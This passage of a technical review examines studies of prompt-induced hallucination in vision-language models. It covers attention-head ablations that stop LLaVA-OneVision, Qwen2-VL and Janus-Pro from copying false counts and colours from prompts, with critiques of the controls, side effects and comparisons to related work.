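| LLaVA-OneVision, before | 42.58 | 45.68 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, after | 1.42 | 77.80 | 12.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, before | 56.51 | 37.70 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, after | 3.22 | 70.66 | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| Janus-Pro, before | 64.10 | 30.54 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Janus-Pro, after | 10.19 | 70.90 | 14.7 | 4.2 |

The abstract of *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* gives the reduction as "at least 40%", meaning percentage points. LLaVA-OneVision has the smallest drop, from 42.58 to 1.42 per cent, or 41.16 points, and the other two models drop by more than 53 points. Read as a relative reduction, the abstract's figure understates the effect. Relative to the original rates, the reductions are 97 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision, 94 for Qwen2-VL and 84 for Janus-Pro, so the model with the smallest drop in points has the largest relative reduction.

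The sample answers show the same change, and the invented details disappear along with the false number. Qwen2-VL now describes two stemless wine glasses instead of 52 in a grid, and Janus-Pro describes four aircraft instead of nine.

However, some answers that no longer match the prompt are still incorrect, so the fall in prompt match alone overstates the gain in correct answers. In Qwen2-VL, prompt match falls by 53 points while true-count match rises by 33. The other 20 points are answers that give some other wrong number or no number. In LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro, these two kinds of answer account for between a fifth and a quarter of the fall in prompt match.

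The ablation probably also makes some correct answers wrong. In Janus-Pro, 64.10 per cent of answers copied the prompt. Correcting 77.91 per cent of these, the ablation's success rate, should raise the true-count match by about 50 points, but it rises by only 40. If that success rate holds for all the false prompts, the ablation must have changed at least 10 points' worth of answers from the true count to something else. The figure is about 3 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 5 for Qwen2-VL. These estimates are rough because the search seems to have used only part of the data, but they suggest that the ranking is flawed because it ignores the errors caused by removing a head and counts only those corrected.

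### Random heads and the choice of test data

As a control, Rudman and colleagues ablate randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which changes the counting results only slightly. Using the same layers matters because layer 0 feeds every later layer, so a change there can spread through the whole network. If disturbing layer 0 were enough to stop the copying, ablating random heads in that layer would have stopped it too.

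This control does not rule out selection effects. A head may rank high partly because it happens to suit those images, so researchers who pick the best of 784 heads and test them on the same answers will overestimate their effect. The usual remedy is to choose the heads on one set of images and measure their effect on another. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, for instance, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose heads on 256 samples and tested them on 500 others. Rudman and colleagues describe no such split for choosing either the heads or the size of the group.

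A split would have to separate images, not just prompts, because each image appears with several offsets. A head chosen because it corrects "eight" for a picture of seven forks would have an advantage on "nine" for the same picture.

Selection could have added some of the weaker heads to the lists and a few points to the group results, but it cannot have produced a fall in prompt match from 42.58 to 1.42 per cent. If a head in Qwen2-VL really corrected 2 per cent of the copied numbers, chance would typically move its score by about 0.7 points in a sample of 383 answers, and the highest score among several hundred such heads might be 4 or 5 per cent. That is close to the lowest scores on Qwen2-VL's list but far below 38.90 or 26.89. For LLaVA-OneVision, the standard error on the score of L0H3 is about 3 points. The effect of the same heads also transferred to colour prompts on different images,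 which makes a pure selection effect unlikely.

### Side effects on other tasks

Rudman and colleagues also check the models for damage with neutral counting questions and three general benchmarks.

Ablating the heads raises LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the neutral question from 76.89 to 81.24 per cent, a net gain of 19 correct answers across 437 images. Janus-Pro barely changes, and Qwen2-VL shows no comparable gain. LLaVA-OneVision's gain is surprising because the neutral question contains no false number to copy, and it suggests that the ablated heads in this model do something besides repeating the prompt. The strength of this evidence depends on how many correct answers the ablation spoiled. If it corrected 60 answers and spoiled 41, the difference would be close to what chance alone could produce, whereas 19 corrections with no losses would be clear evidence.

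Without these heads, LLaVA-OneVision gives the true count 81.24 per cent of the time after a neutral question and 77.80 per cent of the time after a false prompt. If the averages in the previous table cover all images, including those that the model miscounts, the false prompt would have little remaining effect. If they cover only images that the model originally counted correctly, it still fails on more than a fifth of them after a false prompt.

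The three general benchmarks are CalTech101, a set of pictures of objects from 101 categories; MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that combine several skills; and POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in the picture. Some scores fall slightly after the ablation, but Rudman and colleagues conclude that general performance does not suffer.

These benchmarks are a reasonable check for broad damage. They are less suited to detecting trouble with tasks where repeating the prompt is right, which is the damage one would expect from losing these heads. Naming an object in a photograph does not require the model to copy a number from the prompt, and a question from POPE needs only a yes or a no. A better test would ask for a caption that includes a given date, or for the price of 12 items when the user states the price of one. It would also include prompts where the user knows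 better than the model. If a user correctly refers to 43 people in a crowded photograph, a model that can no longer copy the number may replace it with its own worse estimate.

### Early layers

Rudman and colleagues conclude that the error arises primarily in the early layers of the language backbone, where the model probably processes the number before it combines text and image. The two leading heads of every model are in layers 0 and 1. These two layers contain 15 of the 30 heads in the three lists, compared with about two expected by chance.

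The other 15 are all in the middle of the network, between layers 7 and 17. The balance also differs between the models.

| Model | Heads in layers 0–1 | Heads in layers 7–17 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 5 | 5 |
| Janus-Pro | 3 | 7 |

"Primarily early" fairly describes the heads in LLaVA-OneVision. It also fits Qwen2-VL if the heads are judged by strength, since the group the researchers use contains only L0H3, L0H6 and L11H15. It does not fit Janus-Pro well, because most of the ten heads they switch off in that model are in the middle layers. Heads that late could already be involved in comparing the two counts. Ablating the early and middle heads separately would show how much each group contributes.

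Another reason for caution about layer 0 is that its heads are the first to process the prompt, so removing one changes the input to everything that follows. A high success rate then shows that the number's route to the answer depends on what this head does to the prompt, but the choice between the two counts could still happen much later. Jiang and colleagues, who use a different causal method on other models and other kinds of conflict, find the influential heads mainly in the middle and deep layers.

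### The shared language backbone

Five heads appear in the top ten of both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision: L0H3, L0H6, L0H11, L0H24 and L11H15. L0H3 and L0H6 also have the same rank in both models. If each list were a random choice of ten heads out of 784, the expected overlap would be 10 × 10 / 784, or about 0.13 heads.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the coincidence, because both lists draw heavily on the 28 heads in layer 0, which makes overlap more likely. LLaVA-OneVision has seven heads from that layer and Qwen2-VL has five, so if the heads within it were chosen at random, the lists would share 7 × 5 / 28 = 1.25 of them on average. The expected overlap is therefore closer to one head than to 0.13. The lists share four layer 0 heads, and an overlap of at least four would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Both also include L11H15, so the agreement is real.

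Comparing head labels between these two models makes sense only because both started from Qwen2. Head numbers are arbitrary, so heads with the same number in separately trained networks have no special relation. Janus-Pro's list also includes L0H24, but that model has a different backbone, so the match is a coincidence.

The two Qwen2-based models have different vision encoders, so Rudman and colleagues infer that the heads come mostly from the shared backbone rather than from anything specific to vision. If so, the error would be inherited from the text model. A text model learns to repeat numbers from its context, which is nearly always right when there is no image to contradict them, and it would keep doing this after developers add a vision encoder.

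The overlap could also have arisen during later training. Two models that start from the same weights and then learn similar tasks may adapt the same heads to the same new purpose because those heads were the easiest to adapt. The backbone would then determine which heads do the copying, but later training would teach the models to copy false numbers about images. The attention maps give some reason to take this explanation seriously. In LLaVA-OneVision, L0H3 attends almost entirely to nearby text, while in Qwen2-VL the same head also attends to image tokens, so its behaviour has changed in at least one of the models since they shared weights.

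Running the search on the original Qwen2, which has never processed an image, would help to decide between these explanations. A sentence could replace the picture, as in "The photo shows three waterlilies. Describe the four waterlilies in the photo." The researchers would keep the cases where Qwen2 reports three when asked a neutral question and four when given the false prompt, then switch off its heads one by one. If switching off L0H3 and L0H6 again had the largest effects, the copying mechanism would predate any training on images. If these heads had no special effect, their role in the two vision-language models would more likely come from that training.

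## What changes when those heads are switched off

Switching off the PIH heads could make a model report three flowers instead of four in two ways. It might reduce the text's contribution in the additive rule, if the heads carry the prompt's number to the answer, or increase the image's contribution, if they draw attention away from the image. Only the sum decides the answer, so a corrected count fits either explanation. Rudman and colleagues also examine the wording of the answers, the models' probabilities and the attention in other layers, and conclude that both changes occur.

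LLaVA-OneVision's gain on neutral counting questions, which contain no number to copy, already suggests that more than copying changes in that model.

### Content and form

An answer can repeat a prompt's content, its form, or both. The table applies the paper's categories to an image of two cats and an image of a yellow banana.

| Category | Prompt: "Describe the 3 cats" | Prompt: "Describe the purple banana" |
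|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | "There are 3 cats." | "The purple banana" |
| Soft copying | "There are three cats." | "The banana is purple." |
| Format copying | "There are 2 cats." | "The yellow banana" |
| No copying | "There are two cats." | "The banana is yellow." |

"Form" means something different in each task. In counting, an answer keeps the prompt's form if it uses a digit, because every prompt writes the number as a digit. In the colour task, an answer keeps the form if the colour comes before the noun. English normally puts colours there anyway, so the model may write "the yellow banana" without copying the prompt. Asking it to describe the banana, with no colour in the prompt, would show how often it uses that phrase on its own.

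*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* also uses "format copying" in two senses. Its definition requires the correct content, but it reports a rate before ablation of over 90 per cent of colour answers for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro, which is true only if exact copying counts as well. Under the strict definition, which applies below, LLaVA-OneVision's rate is zero.

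### Heads from the counting task applied to colour

Rudman and colleagues chose the heads using counting prompts, then switched off the same heads and tested the models on prompts that stated false colours. Each cell shows the percentage of answers before and after the ablation.

| Answer | LLaVA-OneVision | Janus-Pro | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| False colour, prompt's wording (exact copying) | 93.61 → 3.51 | 82.76 → 41.13 | 28.87 → 14.09 |
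| False colour, new wording (soft copying) | 5.43 → 1.28 | 2.46 → 3.45 | 50.86 → 6.19 |
| True colour, prompt's wording (format copying) | 0.00 → 33.23 | 9.61 → 24.14 | 11.34 → 39.86 |
| True colour, new wording | 0.96 → 46.01 | 5.17 → 20.94 | 8.93 → 30.24 |
| No colour | 0.00 → 15.97 | 0.00 → 10.34 | 0.00 → 9.62 |
| Total PIH | 99.04 → 4.79 | 85.22 → 44.58 | 79.73 → 20.28 |

The heads evidently affect more than counting. Switching them off removes 95 per cent of the colour errors in LLaVA-OneVision, almost the same share as in counting. In Qwen2-VL it removes 75 per cent, compared with 94 in counting, and in Janus-Pro 48 per cent, compared with 84. For colours, Janus-Pro may use additional heads that the counting search could not find. Repeating the search with colour prompts would test this.

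In both tasks, the prompt is "Describe the" followed by a false detail and a noun. The transfer between them therefore doesn't show that these heads matter when a question, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap?", assumes an object that isn't in the image.

The paper counts any answer that avoids the false colour as free of PIH, even one that names no colour. LLaVA-OneVision names the correct colour only about 79 per cent of the time, Qwen2-VL 70 per cent and Janus-Pro 45 per cent. Janus-Pro still gives the false colour almost as often as the correct one.

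Every answer named a colour before the ablation, but 10 to 16 per cent named none after it. Leaving out the colour is legitimate, because the prompt "Describe the purple banana" doesn't ask for it. But these answers give some support to the copying explanation, because if the ablation only strengthened the visual evidence, we would expect the true colour to replace the false one.

The categories also show that a model can copy the prompt's form without copying its content. With the heads switched off, a third of LLaVA-OneVision's answers keep the prompt's word order but give the true colour, whereas none did before. Format copying rises in all three models because many answers that were exact copies now have the right colour in the same place.

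Switching off the heads cuts exact copying by about half in both Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. Soft copying falls by 88 per cent in Qwen2-VL but rises slightly in Janus-Pro, where it was already rare. These are net changes, so some of the exact copies that remain in Qwen2-VL may have been soft copies before.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of heads in text-only models: token induction heads, which copy text word for word, and concept induction heads, which copy meaning and are important for tasks such as translation. Qwen2-VL's three ablated heads might contribute more to copying meaning. Testing them on the text tasks from that paper would check this directly, since both kinds of copying occur without images.

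### Digits and words

The form of an answer is easier to measure in counting tasks, because a program can tell "3" from "three". The next table covers answers that contain a number.

| Model | Digit, wrong (%) | Digit, correct (%) | Word, wrong (%) | Word, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, before | 7.57 | 0.30 | 45.62 | 46.51 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, after | 0.25 | 0.25 | 15.29 | 84.21 |
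| Qwen2-VL, before | 28.44 | 0.05 | 33.11 | 38.40 |
| Qwen2-VL, after | 4.53 | 0.00 | 16.94 | 78.53 |
| Janus-Pro, before | 43.45 | 0.50 | 25.40 | 30.65 |
| Janus-Pro, after | 2.67 | 0.14 | 23.30 | 73.89 |

Before the ablation, 43.95 per cent of Janus-Pro's answers use a digit, and almost all of these are wrong. Its answers in words are correct slightly more than half the time. Correct digit answers make up 0.50 per cent of the total, but would make up about 14 per cent if the choice between digits and words had nothing to do with copying. (The paper's text gives 0.05, which must be a slip, because only 0.50 adds up to the total.) So Janus-Pro often copies the digit when it takes the number from the prompt, and writes a word when it reports its own count. After the ablation, 2.81 per cent of its answers use a digit.

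Ordinary writing style may explain some of this association. English texts often use words for small numbers and digits from ten upwards. In the images of two to nine objects, the true count is always below ten, but given the offsets used in the experiment, about 39 per cent of the false prompts state a number of ten or more. A model that always writes twelve as "12" would produce the same pattern, because it would use digits when it repeated that false number and no longer use them once it stopped repeating it.

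Style alone probably cannot explain Janus-Pro's use of digits, because it uses them more often than prompts with such large numbers occur. In one sample output, it describes "9 planes" in a picture of four. For Qwen2-VL, style could explain most of the digits. Rudman and colleagues could distinguish style from copying by spelling out the number in the prompt. If the digits come from copying, they should then become rare.

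Digits decline even among correct answers, so the authors argue that the loss of digits is not just a by-product of better counting. But very few correct answers used digits to begin with. Qwen2-VL's 0.05 per cent is probably a single answer out of roughly 2,000. If so, the decline is one answer in Qwen2-VL, about one in LLaVA-OneVision and perhaps seven in Janus-Pro.

Soft copying also declines in Janus-Pro's counting answers, though not in the colour task. Before the ablation, between 21 and 25 per cent of all Janus-Pro's counting answers repeat the prompt's number as a word. Afterwards, between 7 and 11 per cent do. The total share of wrong answers in words hardly declines, from 25.40 to 23.30 per cent, because other wrong numbers largely replace the copied ones.

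### When the prompt gives the right number

Rudman and colleagues also measure how the ablation changes the probability of the true count when the prompt is correct, for example "Describe the 3 cats" for a picture of three. They record the probabilities of "3" and "three" separately, and find a different pattern in each model:

| Model | Probability of the digit | Probability of the word | The authors' interpretation |
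|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | Falls | Rises | Less format copying |
| Qwen2-VL | Rises by 13.6% | Falls by 32.6% | More format copying, less soft copying |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Low even before the ablation | Falls by 18% | Less copying of every kind, more use of the image |

These prompts cannot be used to separate copying from counting, because the prompt and the image support the same number. If "three" becomes less probable, the model may be copying less, counting less confidently, or both. For LLaVA-OneVision, the fall in probability is hard to attribute to greater use of the image, because that should make the true count more probable. A more plausible explanation is that losing the text's support outweighed any gain from the image.

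Switching off the PIH heads may also do harm when the prompt is right, since they seem to help in that case, at least in LLaVA-OneVision. In Qwen2-VL, the probability of the true count falls by 19 points across both forms, if the paper's figures are percentage points. This drop need not change the answer, but it leaves less margin for error.

According to the paper, Qwen2-VL's corrected answers increasingly follow the digit format of the prompt, but the model's answers to false prompts conflict with this interpretation. In the table of digits and words, none of its correct answers after the ablation uses a digit, while 78.53 per cent of all its answers with a number are correct and in words. The ablation may change the probability of "3" under a correct prompt, but it doesn't make Qwen2-VL correct false prompts in digits.

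Their other evidence comes from the colour task, where Qwen2-VL's use of the prompt's wording (exact and format copying combined) rises from 40.21 to 53.95 per cent. On the same measure, LLaVA-OneVision falls from 93.61 to 36.74 per cent and Janus-Pro from 92.37 to 65.27, so the models do differ in how they phrase their answers. But Qwen2-VL started much lower, and after the ablation all three use the prompt's wording in a third to two-thirds of answers. The models may differ more in how often they used the prompt's wording before the ablation than in what the heads do.

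### Where the top heads attend

A simple copying head would give a large attention weight to the prompt's number when the model is about to write its own number. Rudman and colleagues looked for this by averaging the attention weights of each model's highest-ranked head over all samples. None of the three averaged attention maps shows a clear peak at the prompt's number.

L0H3 attends mostly to nearby text in LLaVA-OneVision, and also to image tokens in Qwen2-VL. A head limited to nearby text cannot copy "four" from the prompt to a distant answer in one step. It could still contribute to the copying, for instance by adding information about "four" to the vector at "waterlilies", which a head in a later layer could then copy to the answer. L11H15, one of the top four heads in both Qwen2-based models, is in a late enough layer to do this second step, though the paper does not trace such a path.

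Janus-Pro's top head, L0H20, fits the copying account worst. It attends almost entirely to image tokens, yet switching it off corrects 31 per cent of the copied numbers. In layer 0, the image tokens contain nothing from the prompt, so the head cannot get the false number from them.

The map may exaggerate how specifically this head attends to the image. Rudman and colleagues add up the weights of nearly all the image tokens and display them as one column. Janus-Pro's encoder divides a 384 by 384 pixel image into 16 by 16 patches, which gives 576 tokens. With perhaps thirty text tokens beside them, a head that weighted every token equally would appear to put 95 per cent of its attention on the image.

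Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average, so it can change the answer only through positions where the two differ. A small attention weight on the number at one or two positions could therefore have a large effect, yet not be visible in an average attention map dominated by the image. Ablating the head at one position at a time would show which positions matter.

The maps also don't show what a head adds to the network. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) measures this separately in models that search several images for the relevant one. It ranks heads in two ways, by how strongly they attend to the correct image and by how much recoverable information they add. Only 35 to 47 heads appear in the top 100 of both lists. For PIH heads, the corresponding measurement would be whether the output of L0H20 makes the prompt's number more probable, regardless of where the head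 attends.

The published maps cover only one head per model. Janus-Pro's other ablated heads may behave more like copying heads, especially the seven in the middle layers.

### More attention to the image

Attention to the image increases when the heads are switched off, as the second explanation predicts. For each layer, Rudman and colleagues measure how much attention the answer's tokens give to the image. The largest rise in any layer is 0.121 in LLaVA-OneVision, 0.053 in Qwen2-VL and 0.037 in Janus-Pro, where 1 is all of the layer's attention. Smaller rises occur in other layers.

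LLaVA-OneVision's largest rise is in layer 2. The text places the largest rise in layer 22 for Qwen2-VL and layer 27 for Janus-Pro, but the figure caption reverses these numbers. Both models have layers with these numbers, so their depth doesn't show which version is correct. The revised preprint of April 2026 corrects neither this discrepancy nor the error involving the 0.05 per cent figure. Readers who need the exact layers can check them with the released code.

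Attention to the image rises most in LLaVA-OneVision, followed by Qwen2-VL and then Janus-Pro. The models rank in the same order for improvement on neutral counting questions and for reduction in colour errors, as one would expect if attention to the image improved the answers. With only three models, though, each of these rankings would match the attention ranking by chance one time in six. The gain in correct counts after false prompts follows a different order, with Janus-Pro gaining the most.

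The increase could also be a side effect of the ablation. Switching off a head replaces its output but does not change the attention weights it computes from its input, so any increase must come from heads in later layers responding to altered vectors, or from the model generating a different answer. Rudman and colleagues acknowledge these secondary effects but do not trace them. In LLaVA-OneVision, seven of the ten ablated heads are in layer 0, just before the largest rise, and the ablation gives text positions an average output that comes mostly from image positions. This could change how layer 2 distributes its attention even if the model made no better use of the picture.

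Attention shares sum to 1, so the image's share also rises if later heads give less weight to the prompt. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging the raw scores for image tokens before the model converts them into shares. In about 3,000 object mentions in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, these scores predict how often the object is absent from the image. Comparing raw scores before and after ablating the PIH heads could show whether the scores for the image rise or those for the text fall.

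Studies of image captioning disagree about whether models pay less attention to the image when they hallucinate. *AdaIAT* (2026) compares 22,015 mentions of real objects with 9,473 of hallucinated ones and finds that attention to the image is up to about 1.5 times as high for the real objects. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds no systematic difference in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where attention to the image is strongest when the model names an object.

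The position of a word in the caption may explain some of the disagreement. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same range that *AdaIAT* plots. Averaged over whole captions, attention to the image is higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones. But at most individual positions, it is as high or higher for hallucinated objects. The two results differ because attention to the image declines as the caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. When *HaloProbe* compares only first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappears.

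The same problem could affect the measurements on PIH heads, because a model's answers differ before and after the ablation. If the corrected answers are shorter, a larger share of their tokens comes early, where attention to the image is higher, so the average rises even if nothing else changes. Comparing attention only at the position where the model is about to write the number would avoid this.

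A model can attend to the right part of an image without using what is there. Wang, Yang and colleagues hide the regions that receive the most attention when LLaVA-1.5-7B names an absent object. In about a third of cases, the model still names the object. The vectors at those regions often identify the object that is really there in these cases, but the model names the one it expects in the scene. None of these captions involved a false prompt, but the result shows why greater attention to three flowers would not by itself explain an answer of "three".

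A more direct test would switch off the PIH heads while holding the attention weights in all later layers at their original values. If the model still corrected "four" to "three", the correction would not depend on the increase in attention to the image. The reverse test would leave the heads on and raise the later layers' attention to the image by the amount seen after the ablation. If that corrected few answers, the increase would be mainly a side effect.

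## Other causal tests of attention in conflicts between text and image

Rudman and colleagues could remove most copied numbers in each of three models by switching off between three and ten attention heads. Other researchers have intervened on heads in different models and kinds of conflict. Most also find that a limited group of heads can influence which of two competing answers the model gives, but they locate those heads in different layers, and one search found no responsible head. The methods also differ in what they remove, which may explain part of the disagreement.

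### Swapping a head's output or setting it to zero

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output that the same head produced on another input. The researcher runs the model on the same image twice, once with the false prompt x and once with a neutral prompt x′, and inserts the head's output from the neutral run into the run with the false prompt:

$$H^{(l,h)}(x)\;\leftarrow\;H^{(l,h)}(x').$$

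The rest of the network then computes its answer as usual. If "four" becomes less probable, the head was adding support for "four" that depended on the false prompt. Zero ablation is simpler because it sets the head's output to zero and needs no second run.

Suppose a head favours the answer "four" by 3 units after the false prompt and by 2 units after the neutral one. Patching removes the 1 unit that the false prompt caused, while zero ablation removes all 3. Mean ablation, as Rudman and colleagues use it, removes whatever varies between token positions, which could be more or less than either. So the same head can rank high under one method and low under another.

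*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) uses patching to test whether a head's output is sufficient to change the answer, and ablation to test whether the head is necessary for the answer. A head can pass the first test and fail the second if other heads can have the same effect.

Patching is harder when two prompts differ in length, because their tokens do not line up. Researchers therefore often patch only the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer. This can miss the effects of early heads. For example, if a head in layer 0 adds information about "four" to the vector at "waterlilies", patching the head's output at the last position does not change what it added at "waterlilies".

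### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

Jiang and colleagues carried out the closest parallel to the search for PIH heads. Their questions come from MMMC, a benchmark in which each false question about an image has a neutral counterpart. They rank the heads on questions that presuppose an absent object, because both the false and the correct answer are then single tokens. For each input x they compute the "hallucination advantage",

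$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\log p(y_h\mid x)-\log p(y_f\mid x),$$

where y_h is the answer that fits the false premise and y_f the one that fits the image. A head's importance is the average fall in this advantage over 256 training samples when its output from the neutral run replaces its output from the false run:

$$\bar I_{l,h}=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}(x\text{ with head }(l,h)\text{ patched})\big].$$

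If patching lowers the advantage from 1.2 to 0.7, the head scores 0.5 on that sample and counts as a driving head, because its normal output was pushing the model towards the false answer. If patching raises the advantage to 1.5, the head scores −0.3 and counts as a resisting head. Jiang and colleagues call the method path patching, but that name usually refers to a stricter technique that follows a change along chosen connections. They let the change affect everything downstream.

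The driving influence is larger in total and spread more widely across heads. Across the five models, the positive scores add up to 1.51 times the negative ones on average. The five strongest heads account for 14.0 per cent of the driving influence but 27.2 per cent of the resisting influence.

The researchers then zero-ablated the heads while the models answered 500 held-out questions. In all five models, removing the driving heads lowered the share of answers that followed the false premise, and removing the resisting heads raised it. Removing 30 heads of each kind together produced a share between these two results, often close to or above the original. Removing random heads changed the share little, averaged over five draws.

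The paper plots the rates for these five conditions without printing the numbers, but it tabulates how removing the driving heads affects four types of conflict. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that follow the false premise before and after the ablation. SCI is a separate test in which the text names a different object from the one in the image.

| Model | Heads removed | Absent object | Wrong attribute | Wrong relation | SCI |
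|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.83 → 22.50 | 55.35 → 48.43 | 56.87 → 47.44 | 64.00 → 48.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.51 → 25.93 | 55.66 → 44.34 | 58.76 → 55.52 | 44.60 → 39.10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.39 → 22.43 | 65.41 → 33.02 | 67.65 → 47.71 | 94.80 → 76.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.03 → 42.87 | 84.91 → 59.12 | 80.32 → 62.26 | 94.00 → 75.60 |
| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.35 → 66.13 | 94.34 → 77.36 | 92.45 → 79.51 | 99.20 → 95.00 |

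The percentages are consistent with totals of 1,311 questions about absent objects, 318 about attributes, 371 about relations and 500 from SCI. With that many questions, most of the drops are too large to be chance, though Qwen3-VL's drop on relations is only 12 answers.

All 20 rates fall, although Jiang and colleagues chose the heads using only questions about absent objects. This result resembles the transfer of PIH heads from counting to colour, and extends the finding to questions such as "What colour is the chair?", which the experiments on PIH heads did not cover.

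However, the effect is much smaller. On absent objects, removing 30 to 64 heads eliminates 15 to 49 per cent of the errors, whereas removing three to ten PIH heads eliminated 84 to 97 per cent of the copied numbers. LLaVA-7B still accepts the absent object in two-thirds of cases after losing 64 heads. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the newer result is more consistent with an influence spread across many heads than with one concentrated in a few.

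The table also doesn't show how many answers became correct. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged only whether each answer followed the false premise, so an incoherent answer could count as an improvement. In a check of 100 answers, human judgements agreed with these labels 89 per cent of the time.

When Jiang and colleagues split the selection data in half and ranked the heads on each half, the two lists of 30 driving heads shared 79.6 per cent of their members on average, and the lists of resisting heads shared 64.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues drew their random control heads from the whole network instead of from the same layers, which made their control weaker than that of Rudman and colleagues.

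### Different layers, no direct comparison

Driving and resisting heads both cluster in the middle and deep layers of all five models, while half of the 30 listed PIH heads are in layers 0 and 1. It is unknown whether any PIH head is also a driving or resisting head, because Rudman and colleagues studied three other models and neither team tested the other's heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the closest relative of Qwen2-VL-7B, but it has a newer language backbone, so the head labels may not correspond.

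Jiang and colleagues do not say which token positions they patched. If they patched only the last position, their ranking could easily have missed early heads that act on the words of the question. Rudman and colleagues may have overestimated the role of layer 0, which feeds every later layer. Running both methods on Qwen2-VL-7B with the same false prompts would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

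The choice of replacement value also matters. Jiang and colleagues used zero ablation because replacing outputs with their mean made the models generate unstable text. Rudman and colleagues did not have this problem with small groups of heads, although the number of corrected answers in Qwen2-VL fell sharply when they removed ten heads.

### A search that found no responsible head

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, applied the PIH method to a different kind of error. They showed models images of two flat surfaces that meet in a fold, like an open book, and asked how steeply the surfaces slant. The only clue is the distortion of the polka dots on them. The true angles take 200 different values, but the models' answers cluster at a few, most often 0°, 45° and −45°. Qwen2-VL-7B answers −45° for 94 per cent of the images.

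The language backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-3B has access to the slant of an image, but the model's answers hardly depend on it. A linear formula applied to the image tokens that enter the backbone accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in slant across new images.

To see whether a particular head was responsible, the researchers ablated every head in two models, one at a time, and repeated the test on 400 images. They replaced each head's output with its average over all images and token positions. Neither the 576 ablations in Qwen2.5-VL-3B nor the 784 in Qwen2-VL-7B produced answers that varied smoothly with the slant. Most ablations only changed which images received which of the favoured numbers. (An appendix gives 504 ablations for the smaller model, based on 14 heads per layer instead of 16, which is probably a slip.)

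This result places less of a limit on the few-heads explanation than it first seems to. A favoured value such as −45° does not appear in the prompt, so the model is not copying it. In the counting experiment, the model could also already give the right answer, and removing a few heads only had to stop them from interfering with it. No prompt gets these models to report the slant correctly, so they may not have a correct answer that removing heads could recover. The researchers also did not try removing groups of heads, and even in the counting task, removing the best single head corrected fewer than half of the errors.

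Switching off head L5H19 made a model copy from its prompt. One version of the prompt contains a sample answer of −23°, and −23 appeared among the model's answers. The model must have been Qwen2-VL-7B, since the smaller model has no head 19. This is only one example, but it suggests that some heads normally suppress copying, as the resisting heads of Jiang and colleagues do.

The clustering also occurs outside small open models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answers −45° for 301 of the 400 images, and the answers of each of the 12 additional models account for at most 16 per cent of the variation in slant.

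### Overriding the image with stored knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues study a conflict between the image and knowledge in the model's weights. They show models a blue strawberry and ask either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" Neither question contains a false statement, so this is not PIH. The usual error is also the reverse of PIH, because the models tend to follow the image too closely and answer "blue" to both questions. Their accuracy on the second question is 92 to 96 per cent when the strawberry is red but 18 to 56 per cent when it is blue.

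To find the heads that retrieve the stored colour, the researchers patch head outputs at the last position between runs with the two questions. They measure how far each head moves the model from one answer towards the other, and call the heads with the largest effect "promoting". They then zero-ablate all the promoting heads together, using only images for which the model originally answered both questions correctly. The paper's percentages are consistent with the image counts below, out of the dataset's 469 images.

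| Model | Promoting heads | Images | Knowledge answers that flip (%) | Image answers that flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 73 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 212 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 | 80 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 121 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 177 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these heads, the models mostly answer "blue" even when asked for the usual colour, while their answers about the image barely change. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the image determines the answer by default and that a small set of heads can override it with stored knowledge. These heads are mainly in the second half of the network, far from the leading PIH heads.

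The researchers find few important heads partly because of how they select them. They classify a head as important if its score lies more than two standard deviations from the average along the main direction of variation. If the scores were normally distributed, this rule would select about 4.6 per cent of heads regardless of what the heads do, and the paper reports 2.5 to 4.8 per cent. The ablation results are much better evidence that a few heads matter.

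Comparing the two questions finds heads that respond to what the question asks for, which may also favour the conclusion that models follow the image by default. When the researchers keep the question fixed and change the image, removing the heads found this way flips between 1.8 and 40.6 per cent of the answers about the image. These answers are still more robust than the knowledge answers, but in some models the difference is smaller than the table suggests.

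A second dataset, WHOOPS!, contains other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Repeating the search on it recovers 83 to 100 per cent of the promoting heads, so they are not specific to colour. Ablation flips 38 to 59 per cent of the knowledge answers and 4 to 14 per cent of the image answers. Each model has only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference between these rates is not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

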